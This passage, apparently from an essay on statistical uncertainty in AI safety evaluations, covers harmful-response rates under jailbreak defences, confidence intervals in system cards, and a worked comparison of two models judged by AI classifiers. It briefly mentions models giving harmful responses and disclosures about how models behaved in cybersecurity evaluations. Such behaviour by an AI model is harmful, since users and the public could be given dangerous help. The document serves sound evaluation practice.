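| Earlier defence | 32.4% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.4% to 35.5% |
| New defence | 29.4% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26.3% to 32.5% |
| Safest of eight responses | 19.0% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 16.7% to 21.5% |

The standard errors across prompts are about twice as large as those across seeds for the first three versions and three times as large for the last. Picking the safest of eight responses makes each prompt's result more consistent between seeds, so error bars based only on seeds understate the uncertainty most for the best-performing method.

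Yusuf and colleagues also compare versions prompt by prompt. On another set of prompts, Dream 7B had a harmful response rate of 27.7% (24.8% to 30.8%) under the new defence with an extra early stage and 22.7% (19.7% to 25.7%) under the earlier defence. The paired interval for the difference runs from 2.6 to 7.5 points, so the earlier defence was clearly safer on these prompts, even though the two separate intervals overlap. These results still depend on the judge, and for the toxic-continuation prompts the same classifier helped select the prompts and judged the responses.

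#### System cards

The system cards companies publish with new models matter more, because they inform release decisions. According to Messing, OpenAI computed the intervals in its GPT-5 system card (2025) by resampling the attempts at each problem, and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such intervals support claims only about the tested problems, so Messing advises treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

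He shows how much this can matter with a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a capability benchmark. The published intervals, which count only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once he also counted variation from the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Some of these models may still differ, since intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, but the published intervals made the ranking look more certain than it was.

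Anthropic's automated audits now use about 2,100 scenarios per model, which addresses much of the item sampling problem. An interval based on them still treats the judge, the investigator model and the mix of situations as fixed. Comparing two companies' system cards is harder still, because the companies use different scenarios, judges and numbers of attempts. Such a comparison fails the first condition regardless of the intervals.

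Government evaluators also have to choose what to resample. An agency that follows NIST's guidance would state whether its intervals apply to a fixed benchmark or a wider population, but the guidance doesn't settle which population of misuse attempts a government should care about.

A company's overall risk assessment can also change for reasons that no error bar would include. In September 2026, the Anthropic system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A few incidents outside the planned tests affected the assessment more than thousands of scored conversations did, which seems reasonable if the incidents revealed a type of situation that the tests had left out.

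### From counts to a conclusion

Suppose the evaluator from the previous section runs the final design, with 35 scenario families, 21 requests per family and five daily runs. Each model produces 3,675 responses, and two judges label each response.

| Responses labelled harmful | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 390 of 3,675 (10.6%) | 285 of 3,675 (7.8%) | 2.9 |
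| Second judge | 345 of 3,675 (9.4%) | 275 of 3,675 (7.5%) | 1.9 |
| Both judges' labels | 735 of 7,350 (10.0%) | 560 of 7,350 (7.6%) | 2.4 |

To get an error bar for new families, the evaluator subtracts model B's harmful labels from model A's within each family. Each family has 210 labels per model. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the differences take only five values:

| A's harmful labels minus B's | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
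|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 2 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

The average difference is 5 labels out of 210, or 2.4 points. The standard deviation across the 35 families is 9.7 labels, so the standard error is 9.7/√35 = 1.64 labels, or 0.78 points. This is close to the 0.76 points the evaluator forecast for judges who agree about the gap. With 35 families the multiplier is 2.03, so the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.0 points. This single calculation accounts for the pairing, the clusters and the repeated runs.

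The gaps on the five days were 3.2, 1.5, 2.8, 1.7 and 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.74. The rerun variance from the pilot predicts a standard deviation of 0.82, so there is no sign of a shared run effect on the gap, though a small one could easily go undetected in five days.

The same data give shorter intervals for narrower claims, using the variances from the pilot:

| Claim about the gap | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
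|---|---|---|
| On these 735 requests | 0.37 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| On new requests from these 35 families | 0.64 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| On new families of the same kind | 0.78 | 0.8 to 4.0 |

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the judges favour one model. It is reassuring that both judges found a gap in the same direction, but two judges' results are weak evidence of what a third would find. Suppose experts therefore read every flagged response and confirm 90% of the flags for model A and 88% for model B. The gap becomes 2.3 points, so wrongly flagged responses don't explain it. The experts also read 300 unflagged responses from each model and find nothing harmful, so the judges probably missed harm in at most about 1% of each model's unflagged responses. If nearly all of the missed harm came from model B, it could still account for part of the gap.

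Finally, the evaluator counts the requests that drew at least one harmful response in five attempts. There were 112 such requests for model A and 113 for model B, according to the first judge's labels. On those requests, model A gave a harmful response in about 3.5 of five attempts on average, and model B in about 2.5.

The evaluator can then write: "On scenario families like these, model B gave harmful responses 2.4 percentage points less often than model A when each was asked once (95% interval 0.8 to 4.0). Two AI judges labelled the responses, and experts checked every response the judges flagged." Readers can see which population, number of attempts and judges the result is based on, and can question any of these choices.

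The results don't support the unqualified claim that model B is safer. It did worse than model A in ten of the 35 families, and a user who made each request five times would have got harmful help on as many requests from model B as from model A. Nobody tested attacks designed for model B. Model B gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time, which may be too often for release regardless of model A's rate.
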